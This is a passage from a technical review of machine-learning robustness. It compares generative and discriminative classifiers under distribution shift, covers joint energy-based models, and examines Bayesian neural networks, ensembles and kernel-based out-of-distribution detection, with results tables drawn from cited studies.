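| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

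The generative classifier had the highest shifted accuracy on all five datasets, but the margins ranged from 46.5 points on Waterbirds to half a point on CelebA, where sampling equally from each class did almost as well. On CivilComments it made more than twice as many errors on familiar comments as standard training did, so a moderation team would have to value accuracy on the worst group highly to accept it.

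A classifier that is better overall usually does better on shifted data too, so Li, Kumar and Pathak also compared classifiers with the same accuracy on familiar data. On CelebA and CivilComments, and perhaps on Camelyon, the generative classifiers still did better on the shifted data. On Waterbirds and FMoW, they showed the same relationship between familiar and shifted accuracy as the discriminative ones, but with higher accuracy on both. The large gain on Waterbirds may therefore reflect better learning from a small dataset more than a special resistance to shortcuts.

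### Four rival explanations

Li, Kumar and Pathak tested whether generative training helps simply by producing better features, as pretraining does. They moved the class token on CivilComments from the start of the text to the end, so that the network learned log p(x) from the words and log p(y|x) from the final token. Its accuracy was 91.7% on familiar comments and 35.4% on the worst group, almost the same as that of an identical network trained only on log p(y|x).

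This is surprising because log p(x) + log p(y|x) and log p(y) + log p(x|y) both equal the joint log-likelihood. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the label's position would make no difference. With limited data, a network that predicts the label last can base that prediction on a shortcut, like any discriminative classifier. When the label comes first, the network has to learn to use it in predicting every word. Kasa and colleagues compared the same two positions for text classification. Putting the label last was generally better with plentiful data and worse with few examples, and it needed only one pass per text.

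Network size is another possible explanation. The image diffusion model had 395 million parameters, while the smallest residual network had 26 million. Larger residual networks did no better on Waterbirds or Camelyon, but all were still much smaller than the diffusion model. The text experiment is more convincing evidence against this explanation, because its discriminative encoder was larger than its generative model.

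The diffusion model also used compressed images from an encoder that other researchers had trained on extra data. Replacing this encoder with a simple linear compression, fitted to each dataset separately, raised the shifted accuracy on Camelyon from 90.8% to 93.8% but lowered it on Waterbirds from 79.4% to 61.7%. So the encoder accounts for part of the Waterbirds gain, but not most of it.

Finally, pretraining might give discriminative classifiers the same advantage. Pretraining a residual network on ImageNet improved its results on CelebA, but it still trailed the generative classifier when the two were equally accurate on familiar inputs. The researchers tested only this pretrained network, on one dataset, and many current pretrained networks are far stronger.

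### When the core feature is reliable

Li, Kumar and Pathak also compared discriminant analysis, which is generative, with logistic regression without any penalty on large weights, in a case simple enough to analyse. The label y is −1 or +1. A core feature follows a normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation σ. A spurious feature equals yB with probability 90% and −yB otherwise, where B sets its size. About a thousand other features are noise.

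If the features are independent, discriminant analysis weights each one by the difference between its class means divided by its variance within a class. With σ = 0.15 and B = 1, the weight of the core feature is 2/0.0225, or about 89. The spurious feature has class means of ±0.8 and a variance of 0.36, so its weight is 1.6/0.36, or about 4.4, and it has little effect on the classification. In the experiments, discriminant analysis gave the spurious feature almost no weight after as few as 16 examples, whereas logistic regression relied on it until there were thousands of examples.

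The ranking reverses when the core feature is less reliable. With σ = 0.6, the core feature's weight drops to 5.6, while the shortcut's stays at 4.4. An input whose shortcut points the wrong way is misclassified whenever its core feature falls below 0.8 in the direction of the true label, which happens 37% of the time. The ideal weight for the shortcut is log 9, or 2.2, which would lower this error rate to 16%. Discriminant analysis gives the shortcut too much weight because it treats a two-valued feature as normally distributed. In the experiments with σ = 0.6, it did worse than logistic regression on both familiar and shifted data.

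The size of the shortcut makes a difference only to logistic regression. Doubling B halves the weight that discriminant analysis gives the feature, so its influence stays the same. Logistic regression, which here ends up with the widest possible margin, finds a larger feature easier to exploit. By varying B and the amount of noise with 32 training examples, Li, Kumar and Pathak found three common outcomes:

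| Conditions | Better on familiar data | Better on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Much noise | Generative | Generative |
| Little noise | Discriminative | Discriminative |
| Moderate noise and a strong shortcut | Discriminative | Generative |

They place Waterbirds and FMoW in the first row, CelebA and CivilComments in the last, and Camelyon on the border between the two. But they assigned the datasets after seeing the results. Nobody knows how to measure B or the noise in a collection of photographs, so developers can't yet use the analysis to choose a method.

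### Repeating the comparison with other networks

In 2026, Sudakov and colleagues repeated the tests on three of the datasets, replacing both the residual networks and the original diffusion model with transformers. The table shows the accuracy of their smaller networks on shifted data beside that of the earlier residual networks.

| Classifier | CelebA | FMoW | Camelyon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, standard training | 34.2% | 13.7% | 58.1% |
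| Transformer, diffusion | 60.1% | 28.1% | 58.6% |
| Transformer, autoregressive in any order | 60.0% | 27.6% | 78.3% |
| Earlier residual networks, best discriminative method | 68.9% | 31.8% | 78.3% |

Generative training again helped on CelebA and FMoW. On Camelyon, the diffusion classifier had no real advantage over standard training and was slightly worse with larger networks (52.5% against 53.8%), while the any-order model did much better. But none of the generative transformers beat the best earlier residual network on any of the three datasets. Transformers trained from scratch on small datasets are weak baselines, which makes the benefit of generative training look larger. Two diffusion classifiers with different architectures also differ by 32 points on Camelyon, so the network can matter as much as the objective.

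Results on ImageNet are just as uneven. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues tested Diffusion Classifier on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a residual network misclassified them. It labelled 30.2% correctly, compared with 20.8% for the best of seven discriminative networks. This selection favours any classifier whose mistakes differ from those of a residual network. Diffusion Classifier had no such advantage on two other shifted sets, including ObjectNet, where it scored 33.9% and the best discriminative network scored 39.9%. In contrast, the largest model of Sudakov and colleagues did worse on ImageNet-A, recognising 23.3% of the photographs, compared with 34.5% for a version of DINOv2 trained on the same data. It did better on sketches, recognising 45.9% compared with 35.4%.

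### Backgrounds, noise and rare objects

Modelling the whole input also makes a classifier sensitive to all of it. In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) tested Stable Diffusion as a classifier on photographs from 20 ImageNet classes, with the backgrounds altered. They compared it with OpenCLIP, a discriminative model that matches images with captions and uses the same text encoder.

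| Background | Diffusion classifier | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| Conflicting colour | 76.8% | 92.0% |
| Conflicting texture | 72.4% | 90.1% |
| Removed | 81.3% | 97.1% |

This happens because the method adds up the error over the entire image. Suppose the background fills 80% of a picture, and the correct class name lowers the error by 0.03 on the object but raises it by 0.01 on an unusual background. Weighted by area, the gain is 0.006 and the loss is 0.008, so the method picks the wrong class. A perfect model of p(x|y) would not make this mistake. If a background occurs with 95% of one class and 5% of the other, it can shift that model's odds by a factor of at most 19, however many pixels it covers, whereas denoising errors have no such limit. Fathi and colleagues found the same weakness with large objects, which hid changes to small ones. However, the diffusion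 classifier was less likely than OpenCLIP to attribute one object's shape or colour to another.

These experiments used a model trained on captioned images from the web, not on the classes in the test, so they don't directly contradict the results on Waterbirds. But they show that a generative score alone doesn't protect against misleading backgrounds. Diffusion classifiers also often fail on concepts that are rare in the generative model's training data, according to *Self-Improving Diffusion Classifiers with Minority Preference Optimization* (2026).

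For text, Kasa and colleagues deleted random words until a classifier's score fell by 10%. With 12-layer networks, they had to delete 51% of the words for the discriminative encoder, 38% for the autoregressive generative classifier and 54% for the text diffusion model. The autoregressive model was also the most fragile when they replaced words with random ones. A classifier that resists one kind of change therefore may not resist another.

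### Inputs from no known class

The five datasets measure whether a classifier still answers correctly, and none of them contains an unknown class. A generative classifier of cats and dogs still labels an airplane as one of the two, so a developer who wants to reject the picture has to check whether p(x) is too low. This is Bishop's density test, and it can fail because image models tend to give high likelihoods to simple, unfamiliar pictures.

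*Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, by Ethan Fetaya, Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues, tested whether labels improve the densities of a version of Glow that has a separate distribution for each class. They might, because a model needs some information about an image's content to tell cats from dogs. Trained on likelihood alone, the model labelled only 56.8% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, because the label makes up so little of the likelihood. Adding a classification loss raised this to 83.2% but made the likelihood slightly worse.

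Even the more accurate model did not give photographs with the wrong label unusually low likelihoods. With ten classes, a difference of about 20 bits between the right class and the others is enough for 99.999% confidence. But encoding the whole image takes roughly 10,000 bits, and this total varies between photographs by far more than 20 bits, so the likelihood of a cat under the label "truck" is still within the normal range for trucks.

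Fetaya and colleagues then blended pairs of photographs from different classes. The blends had a higher average likelihood than the real photographs, and all of them passed a likelihood threshold that rejected 21% of real test images. But blends of handwritten digits got much lower likelihoods than real digits. To find out why, the researchers placed digits on photographic backgrounds. The model still classified 98% of the digits correctly, but it now gave the blends likelihoods as high as those of real images. A model can therefore classify accurately even though its likelihoods don't separate real images from blends, when most of the image has nothing to do with the label.

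Diffusion classifiers may need more noise samples to judge whether an image is unusual than to choose its label. Using the same noise samples for both classes cancels most of the random variation in the difference between their errors, but a test for unfamiliar inputs uses the error itself, where that variation remains.

Generative classifiers make it easier to add a new class once somebody has identified it and collected examples. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) points out that a model that learns each p(x|y) independently can add a class without retraining on the old data. Discriminative networks tend to forget earlier classes when they train only on new ones.

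### Joint energy-based models

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, tried to get a label and a density from one pass through an ordinary classifier. They read the logits f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on as a joint model:

p(x,y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z and p(x) = Σ exp(fₖ(x)) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one over all possible images. Dividing the first expression by the second cancels Z and gives back the softmax. The logarithm of the sum is the energy score, whose level cross-entropy does not constrain. A joint energy-based model also trains that level by maximising log p(y|x) + log p(x).

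Nobody can compute Z for images, so each training update instead raises the energy score on real images and lowers it on images to which the model currently assigns high probability. To find these high-probability images, the program starts from noise or an earlier result and takes 20 small steps towards higher scores, adding a little noise each time. Each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training update. Training often diverged, and the researchers had to restart it with different settings.

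The resulting network labelled 92.9% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 95.8% for a standard classifier. Most of that loss came from leaving out batch normalisation, a technique that stabilises training, since the same network trained with neither batch normalisation nor the generative term reached 93.6%. Training the logits as separate models of p(x|y) instead gave an accuracy of only 30.1%.

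Grathwohl and colleagues also measured how well various scores detect foreign images after training on CIFAR-10. Besides density and confidence, they tried the steepness of log p(x) around the image, because a high density that falls away sharply suggests a narrow peak with little probability. The AUROCs were:

| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow with class labels, density | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
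| Joint model, density | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Joint model, steepness | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Joint model, confidence | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Standard classifier, confidence | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 |

The joint model's density is a far better detector of unfamiliar inputs than Glow's, which gained nothing from the labels. But on all three sets, it is a worse detector than the same network's confidence. Joint training improved confidence as a detector mainly on faces and made it somewhat worse on house numbers.

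Later versions are more stable, but most still need the sampling loop or a second network that generates the contrasting images. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) notes that researchers have tested these models almost only on images. In the comparison by Sudakov and colleagues, a recent version nearly matched the diffusion classifier on ImageNet (76.4% against 77.1%) but did much worse on ImageNet-A (3.4% against 13.3%).

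## Bayesian neural networks and ensembles

Unlike generative classifiers, which also model the inputs, a Bayesian neural network usually models only p(y|x). It replaces the single set of trained weights with a distribution over all the sets that fit the training data. Networks with these different weights are meant to agree on familiar inputs, where the data constrain them, and disagree on unfamiliar ones.

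### An average over every possible network

In a network, the prior p(θ) over the weights θ is typically a normal distribution around zero for each weight. With training data D, the posterior is

p(θ|D) = p(D|θ) p(θ) / p(D)

The likelihood p(D|θ) is the probability that a network with weights θ gives to the training labels. The averaged prediction for a new input is

p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x,θ) p(θ|D) dθ

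Ordinary training uses the same likelihood and prior as Bayesian inference but finds only one setting of the weights. Minimising cross-entropy plus a penalty on large weights finds the setting with the highest posterior density, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

The exact posterior can't be computed in practice because its denominator, the evidence p(D), averages the likelihood over every possible setting of the weights. For a model with a single slope, one can try a hundred values and add up the results, but for an image network with 11 million weights, trying only ten values of each would require 10 to the power of 11 million combinations. Ancell, Bennett and colleagues (2022), in *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty*, give the integral for p(D) as the reason for using approximations. Even if the evidence were known,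 averaging the predictions would require another integral over the same space.

### Five ways to approximate the posterior

The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network. It measures how sharply the posterior density falls off around the MAP estimate and fits a normal distribution with the same curvature. If the density falls off steeply when a weight changes, the data determine that weight well, and it gets a small variance. Fitting the distribution takes only one more pass through the training data. But a full covariance matrix for 11 million weights has about 10¹⁴ entries, so developers usually keep only the variances, or apply the method only to the last layer.

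Variational inference also usually fits a normal distribution, but learns its means and variances during training. The goal is to find the distribution q(θ) with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior. The unknown evidence adds the same constant to this divergence for every q, so it doesn't affect which q is best. Ancell and colleagues used the method for a network that estimates the brightness of a simulated flash in a noisy image. They ran the network 100 times per image, drawing new weights from q each time, and took the spread of the estimates as the epistemic uncertainty. The spread was low for kinds of image that were common in training and high for kinds that were rare.

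Dropout switches off random units during training. Leaving it on at test time and running the network many times gives a range of predictions, which researchers can interpret as draws from an approximate posterior. The range is limited because every prediction comes from the same trained network with different units switched off.

The members of a deep ensemble start from different random weights, so each ends up near a different peak of the posterior, whereas a single normal distribution covers only the area around one peak. But each member is a single set of weights, so the ensemble leaves out the uncertainty around each peak.

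Sampling methods draw sets of weights from the posterior itself. They can do this without computing p(D), because it cancels in the ratio of the posterior densities of two settings. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the weights as the position of a particle on a surface that is lower where the weights are more probable. It gives the particle a random push, simulates its motion for many small steps, and then accepts or rejects its final position. Given enough time, the accepted positions are distributed according to the posterior, but every step requires the gradient over the entire training set.

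Stochastic-gradient Monte Carlo uses small batches of data instead. Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, show how close this is to ordinary training. The simplest version updates the weights by

θ ← θ + ε g + √(2ε/N) × noise,

where ε is the step size, N the number of training examples, and g the gradient of the log posterior divided by N. Without the noise, this is gradient descent. One run, or chain, tends to stay around one peak, so Duffield and colleagues recommend running several from different starting points. The result is a deep ensemble whose members also vary around their peaks. They note that the noise becomes very small when N is large, so an ordinary ensemble can already serve as a slightly biased approximation of the posterior.

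### Splitting the entropy

The average prediction hides whether the networks agree. The entropy of a prediction is 0 bits if it is certain and 1 bit if it is split evenly between two classes. The standard way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty compares the entropy of the average with the average of the entropies:

epistemic = H[ average of p(y|x,θ) ] − average of H[ p(y|x,θ) ]

The first term on the right is the total uncertainty, and the second is the aleatoric part. The difference is zero when all the networks make the same prediction, and grows as they disagree. For two networks and two classes, it works out as follows, in bits:

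| Predictions of the two networks | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 and 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100/0 and 0/100 | 50/50 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 90/10 and 60/40 | 75/25 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| 99/1 and 99/1, on a foreign input | 99/1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same average, so softmax confidence can't distinguish them. In the first, both networks split their probability between classes, as they should for a photograph halfway between two known classes. In the second, the networks confidently predict different classes, which suggests that the training data didn't determine the answer. In the last row, both networks make the same confident mistake on an unfamiliar input, so total and epistemic uncertainty are both low and neither indicates a problem.

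The formula's two terms also do not fully match what the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" suggest. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the epistemic term need not shrink with more training data. In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, Qchohi and Rossi (2026) trained transformers to infer an arithmetic rule from examples in the prompt, then replaced some of the examples' answers with random ones. Both terms rose, although such noise should mainly raise the aleatoric one.

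The size of the epistemic term depends heavily on the approximation. Liang, Lukens and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Monte Carlo*, trained small networks on the handwritten digits 0 to 7 and tested them on foreign images, including the digits 8 and 9. The average epistemic entropy on the foreign images was 0.12 for an ensemble of ten networks and 0.71 for a long run of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The ensemble's value was also lower on familiar digits it classified correctly (0.01 compared with 0.10), so it underestimates the uncertainty on both kinds of image. This does not necessarily make detection worse, because detection depends only on how the scores rank the images. Liang and colleagues also trained a second classifier to recognise foreign images and wrong answers from such scores. Its AUROC was 0.855 with the ensemble and 0.892 with their best sampling method.

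### Calibration under growing shift

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Expected calibration error measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If a classifier is 90% confident on a group of blurred photographs but labels only 60% of them correctly, the gap for that group is 30 percentage points.

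In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) measured how this gap changes as inputs become less like the training data. They trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each. They compared an ordinary network against temperature scaling, dropout, variational inference, ensembles of ten, and dropout and variational inference applied only to the last layer.

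Accuracy and calibration got worse with stronger distortion for every method. Temperature scaling, with T chosen on familiar images, gave good calibration on those images and on mildly distorted ones, but its calibration error grew considerably as the distortion increased. Ensembles were the most accurate under distortion and the best calibrated when the distortion was strong. Five members gave most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than the standard one under medium or strong distortion, so the ensemble's advantage doesn't come from its size alone.

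Ovadia and colleagues found a similar ranking on other kinds of data. For newsgroup messages, only ensembles consistently became less certain on topics absent from training. To test predictions of clicks on advertisements, the researchers replaced categories in the data with random ones. Ensembles did best at most levels of replacement, though dropout gave better probabilities once more than 60% of the categories were random. Variational inference did best on strongly rotated or shifted handwritten digits, but it performed poorly on the advertisements and was hard to get working on ImageNet.

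All these distorted inputs except the messages on new topics still have a correct label, so the results mostly concern whether a classifier is less confident when it is likely to be wrong. A test with entirely foreign inputs was less encouraging, because most of the methods, trained on handwritten digits, gave confident predictions for pictures of letters.

### What a near-exact posterior does

When a Bayesian method performs badly, its approximation might be at fault. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tried to rule this out by running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo at a scale impractical for a product. They ran a 20-layer residual network on 512 of Google's specialised AI chips. For CIFAR-10, each sample took about 70,000 steps, each using the whole training set. The 720 samples they kept, together with the warm-up, took as much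 computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data.

On new photographs from the same source, the sampled networks were more accurate and gave better probabilities than an ensemble of 50 networks. The ensemble came closer to the near-exact predictions than standard variational inference did, although many researchers consider ensembles non-Bayesian.

On distorted photographs, the near-exact posterior did worst of all the methods in the comparison. At high strengths, even a single ordinary network was more accurate. For detecting foreign images, it was slightly better than the ensemble. These are the AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, using the confidence of the averaged prediction for the first two methods:

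| Foreign images | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Deep ensemble | ODIN | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.882 |
| House numbers | 0.881 | 0.853 | 0.967 | 0.991 |

A very large effort to approximate the posterior accurately thus added 0.004 on one set and 0.028 on the other. Two detectors that need only one trained network did better on both sets, though ODIN's margin on CIFAR-100 was just 0.001. The comparison doesn't test the epistemic term alone, which might have ranked the images differently.

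"Near-exact" also needs qualifying, because although the three chains gave similar predictions for most test images, some of their weights had clearly not converged to the same distribution. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reports, from the same samples, that one chain was less robust than the other two to every distortion, which suggests that the chains were exploring different regions.

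### Dead pixels

Later the same year, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) explained the poor results on distorted images in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. Their simplest example is handwritten digits, whose corner pixels are always black. A black pixel has the value 0, so the weights attached to these pixels never affect a prediction on the training data. Because the data contain no information about these weights, their posterior is the same as their prior. Each sampled network therefore has random values for these weights, while in the MAP estimate the penalty on large weights has pushed them to zero.

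Now suppose that noise raises 100 such pixels in the corners to 0.5, and that the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.3. This noise does not affect the MAP network, but in each sampled network it shifts the input to a hidden unit by a random amount with a standard deviation of √100 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 1.5. The shifts average to zero across the samples, but a rectifier turns every negative input into zero, so a unit whose input would be 0 without the noise outputs 0.6 on average.

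The argument extends to any combination of pixels that is constant in the training data, such as the difference between two neighbouring pixels that always have the same value. In convolutional networks, it applies to constant patterns within the small patches that the filters cover. Noise breaks such patterns, while rotating or shifting an image mostly preserves them, and the sampled networks did suffer most from noise. On the most strongly pixelated CIFAR-10 images, the sampled residual network labelled 44% correctly and the MAP network 69%, although the sampled network was more than five points better on clean images.

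Ensembles avoid the problem because each member is close to a MAP estimate. Dropout and several other approximations also stay close to a MAP estimate. These methods are thus robust on distorted images partly because they do not follow the posterior faithfully.

The prior causes the problem, so Izmailov and colleagues replaced it with one that gives first-layer weights little variance in directions where the training images hardly vary. With this prior, the sampled networks were competitive with ensembles on many distortions, though they still did worse than a single MAP network on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast.

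The discussion above concerns accuracy. Random weights on dead pixels could even help detect unfamiliar inputs, because sampled networks that respond differently to a bright corner are more likely to make different predictions.

### A Bayesian last layer

Hein and colleagues had proved that rectifier networks are overconfident far from the training data. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) showed that an approximation that takes much less computation, a normal distribution over the weights of the last layer, is enough to prevent this when there are two classes.

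Suppose the last-layer weights have mean μ and covariance Σ, and the input has features z. Averaging over the weights then gives approximately the logistic function of

μ·z / √(1 + (π/8) zᵀΣz).

The numerator is the ordinary logit. Far from the data, both it and the square root grow in proportion to the features, because the uncertainty about the logit grows with the logit. The ratio therefore levels off, and the confidence can't exceed the logistic function of ‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8), where λ is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction.

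In the example of two bell curves, the only feature is x itself and the slope is 2. The formula gives these confidences for different amounts of uncertainty about the slope:

| Standard deviation of the slope | x = 1 | x = 10 | Limit far away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 88.1% | 99.9999998% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 87.1% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 84.5% | 95.9% | 96.1% |
| 2 | 77.7% | 83.1% | 83.1% |

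Far from the data, positive slopes give a probability near 1 and negative slopes give a probability near 0, so the average depends on how many plausible slopes are negative. If few are, the average stays high. A wider distribution of slopes lowers it, but also makes the classifier less confident at x = 1, where ordinary inputs are common. Kristiadi and colleagues describe the same trade-off for the variance of the prior, which developers often tune after training.

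One can apply the Laplace approximation to the last layer of an existing network without retraining. The adjusted logit is zero exactly when the original logit is, so the predicted labels don't change. The proof covers two classes, but experiments with more classes also gave good results.

The theorem bounds confidence far from the training data but gives no guarantee for unfamiliar images whose features are as large as those of familiar ones. An unfamiliar object with the features of a typical cat gets the same adjusted logit as the cat. The last-layer methods that Ovadia and colleagues tested were worse than an ordinary network on distorted images and house numbers. Those methods used variational inference and dropout rather than the Laplace approximation, so the results don't contradict the theorem, but they show that a distribution over the last layer isn't enough by itself.

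### The case for sampling

Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that the usual objection to sampling, that it takes too much computation, is out of date. They write that sampling takes about as long as training if each chain starts from an already trained network, whereas it used to take 10 or 100 times longer. On a small regression problem, one chain predicted as well as an ensemble of 35 networks and took less time.

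Liang and colleagues seem to contradict this. They found that sampling the full posterior takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training, however many processors share the work. Their chains started from random draws from the prior, and when they cut the sampling time to that of ordinary training, accuracy on the digits fell from 92% to below 80%. When they replaced the prior with a narrower one centred on the MAP estimate, accuracy recovered to about 93% in the same short time, and the epistemic entropy on foreign images was still almost four times that of the ensemble. Both results favour starting from a trained network, although this explores less of the posterior.

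Sommer and Rügamer also collect recent comparisons on larger networks, in which sampling gave modest gains over ensembles on familiar data. A residual network with 11 million weights reached 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with sampling, compared with 90% for an ensemble. A vision transformer with 22 million weights reached 77% with either method, but sampling gave better probabilities.

In their largest example, Duffield and colleagues fine-tuned the last attention layer of Llama 3, an open language model with 8 billion weights, on science textbooks. They used stochastic-gradient Monte Carlo to produce ten versions of that layer, which has 218 million weights. They tested these on 100 scientific statements with the last word missing, using English versions as familiar inputs and Samoan translations as unfamiliar ones.

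| Model | Score | AUROC | Loss on English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 without fine-tuning | Total uncertainty | 0.62 | 4.68 |
| One fine-tuned network | Total uncertainty | 0.80 | 4.20 |
| Ten samples from one chain | Total uncertainty | 0.85 | 4.28 |
| Ten samples from one chain | Epistemic uncertainty | 0.17 | 4.28 |
| Ten parallel chains | Total uncertainty | 0.90 | 4.40 |
| Ten parallel chains | Epistemic uncertainty | 0.95 | 4.40 |

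The ten parallel chains raised the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.95 but also slightly raised the loss on the English statements. Total uncertainty alone gave two-thirds of the improvement, and splitting the entropy added the rest. Splitting helps here because even familiar sentences often have several reasonable next words, which makes total uncertainty high without any lack of knowledge.

The epistemic score depends heavily on having diverse samples. The single chain's versions of the layer were so similar that their predictions agreed more on Samoan than on English, so the score ranked the two languages in the wrong order.

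The experiment doesn't show that sampling beats an ensemble, because Duffield and colleagues did not test ten ordinary fine-tuned networks. They did make that comparison on film reviews, where adding the noise improved the predictions, but the test reviews came from the same source as the training data. Telling Samoan from English is also easy enough for a simple language detector. The result would mean more if the unfamiliar statements had been in English, on subjects the textbooks don't cover.

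### Why developers rarely use them

Even if sampling becomes as fast as training, predicting with the samples remains slow because every prediction requires one pass per sample. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that recent sampled networks take up to 1,000 times as long to run as a single network, even with the work spread over ten processor cores. They call this the main practical bottleneck and want researchers to find ways to condense many samples into a few informative ones.

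Storage is manageable for small networks but not for large ones. At four bytes per weight, 720 copies of a network with 11 million weights take up about 32 gigabytes. A hundred copies of an 8-billion-weight model would take up 1.6 terabytes at two bytes per weight, and every copy would have to pass through a processor's memory for each prediction. Sampling only a single layer or a small set of added weights avoids most of this but ignores uncertainty about the rest of the model.

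Stochastic-gradient samplers are sensitive to the step size, the batch size and the amount of noise, and there is little guidance on how to choose them. Nobody can verify that a chain has converged in a space with millions of dimensions. Sommer and Rügamer concede this and defend sampling as a better approximation rather than an exact method. Software for storing and serving large collections of samples is also immature.

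Some researchers have doubted whether the posterior is worth approximating, after finding that sharpened versions of it, called cold posteriors, predict better. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found that sharpening was unnecessary on familiar data, and attributed its benefit in earlier work largely to training on altered copies of the images, which doesn't fit neatly into Bayes' rule. But sharpening made their networks more robust to noise.

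Sommer and Rügamer think Bayesian methods are most clearly useful for language models when the model has to choose among fixed answers, as in sorting patients by urgency. They say the benefit for open-ended writing is still unclear. Developers can get some of the advantages today by training five networks with their existing code and averaging the predictions, which takes five times as much computation as one network.

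## When model disagreement misses unfamiliar inputs

Bayesian neural networks can flag an unfamiliar input only if the networks that fit the training data make different predictions for it, and Bayes' rule does not guarantee this. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, imagine a model that can represent only two functions, which differ on every input. Once the data rule out one function, the model has no epistemic uncertainty, even for inputs unlike those it was trained on.

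A neural network can represent many functions. How much the plausible ones disagree away from the training data depends on the prior, which depends partly on the network's architecture.

### What very wide networks assume

Researchers can use very wide networks to rule out a poor approximation of the posterior as the cause of poor detection, because for some tasks they can compute the posterior of such networks exactly in the limit of infinite width. If the weights have suitable normal priors, the untrained network's outputs at any set of inputs approach a joint normal distribution as the layers get wider. A distribution over functions with this property in the limit is called a Gaussian process, and its posterior has an exact formula when the task is to predict a number with normally distributed noise.

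The formula uses the kernel k(x,x′), which here is the covariance between the network's outputs at two inputs before training. The architecture determines the kernel, mainly through the activation function. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, write the variance that remains at a new input x* as

k(x*,x*) − Σ βᵢ k(x*,xᵢ),

where the sum runs over the training inputs xᵢ, and the weights βᵢ depend on x* and the training inputs. The first term is the uncertainty before training, and the sum is the amount that the data remove.

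A radial kernel, exp(−‖x−x′‖²/2ℓ²), depends only on the distance between two inputs and a length scale ℓ. With ℓ = 1 and a single noise-free observation, the remaining variance is 0.22 at a distance of 0.5, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2. With many observations, the sum of kernel terms subtracted from the prior variance behaves like a density estimate that places a small bump on every training input. The uncertainty is then roughly a constant minus p(x), so a model of p(y|x) also indicates where the training inputs are.

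The kernel of a rectifier network lacks both properties behind this result. Its first term grows with the length of the input instead of staying constant, and its covariance does not fall steadily with distance. In a rectifier network without bias terms, multiplying an input by ten multiplies the output by ten. A noise-free observation at x therefore determines the output at 10x exactly, however far 10x is from x. Bias terms weaken this link, but the kernel still depends heavily on the angle between two inputs.

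D'Angelo and Henning tested this on points arranged in two concentric rings. The radial kernel gave high uncertainty in the empty centre and in the gap between the rings, but the rectifier network did not. They found similar patterns in networks of ordinary width, whose posteriors they sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, so the problem is not limited to infinite width. Replacing the rectifier with a cosine function gives a kernel close to the radial one.

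### Does detection cost accuracy?

Images are a harder test for the radial kernel. D'Angelo and Henning trained on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 0 and 1, with 1,000 images per pair. The unfamiliar images were the other digits or pictures of clothing.

| Kernel | Accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radial, ℓ = 1 | 99.35% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| Radial, ℓ = 5 | 99.45% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
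| Radial, ℓ = 10 | 99.42% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| Rectifier, one hidden layer | 98.86% | 0.884 | 0.995 |

The radial kernel detects foreign images no better than the rectifier kernel. Some foreign images are closer to the training images in pixel distance than some familiar test images are, so no single length scale can separate the two groups. Uncertainty that grows with distance helps detect foreign images only if the distance reflects what the images show.

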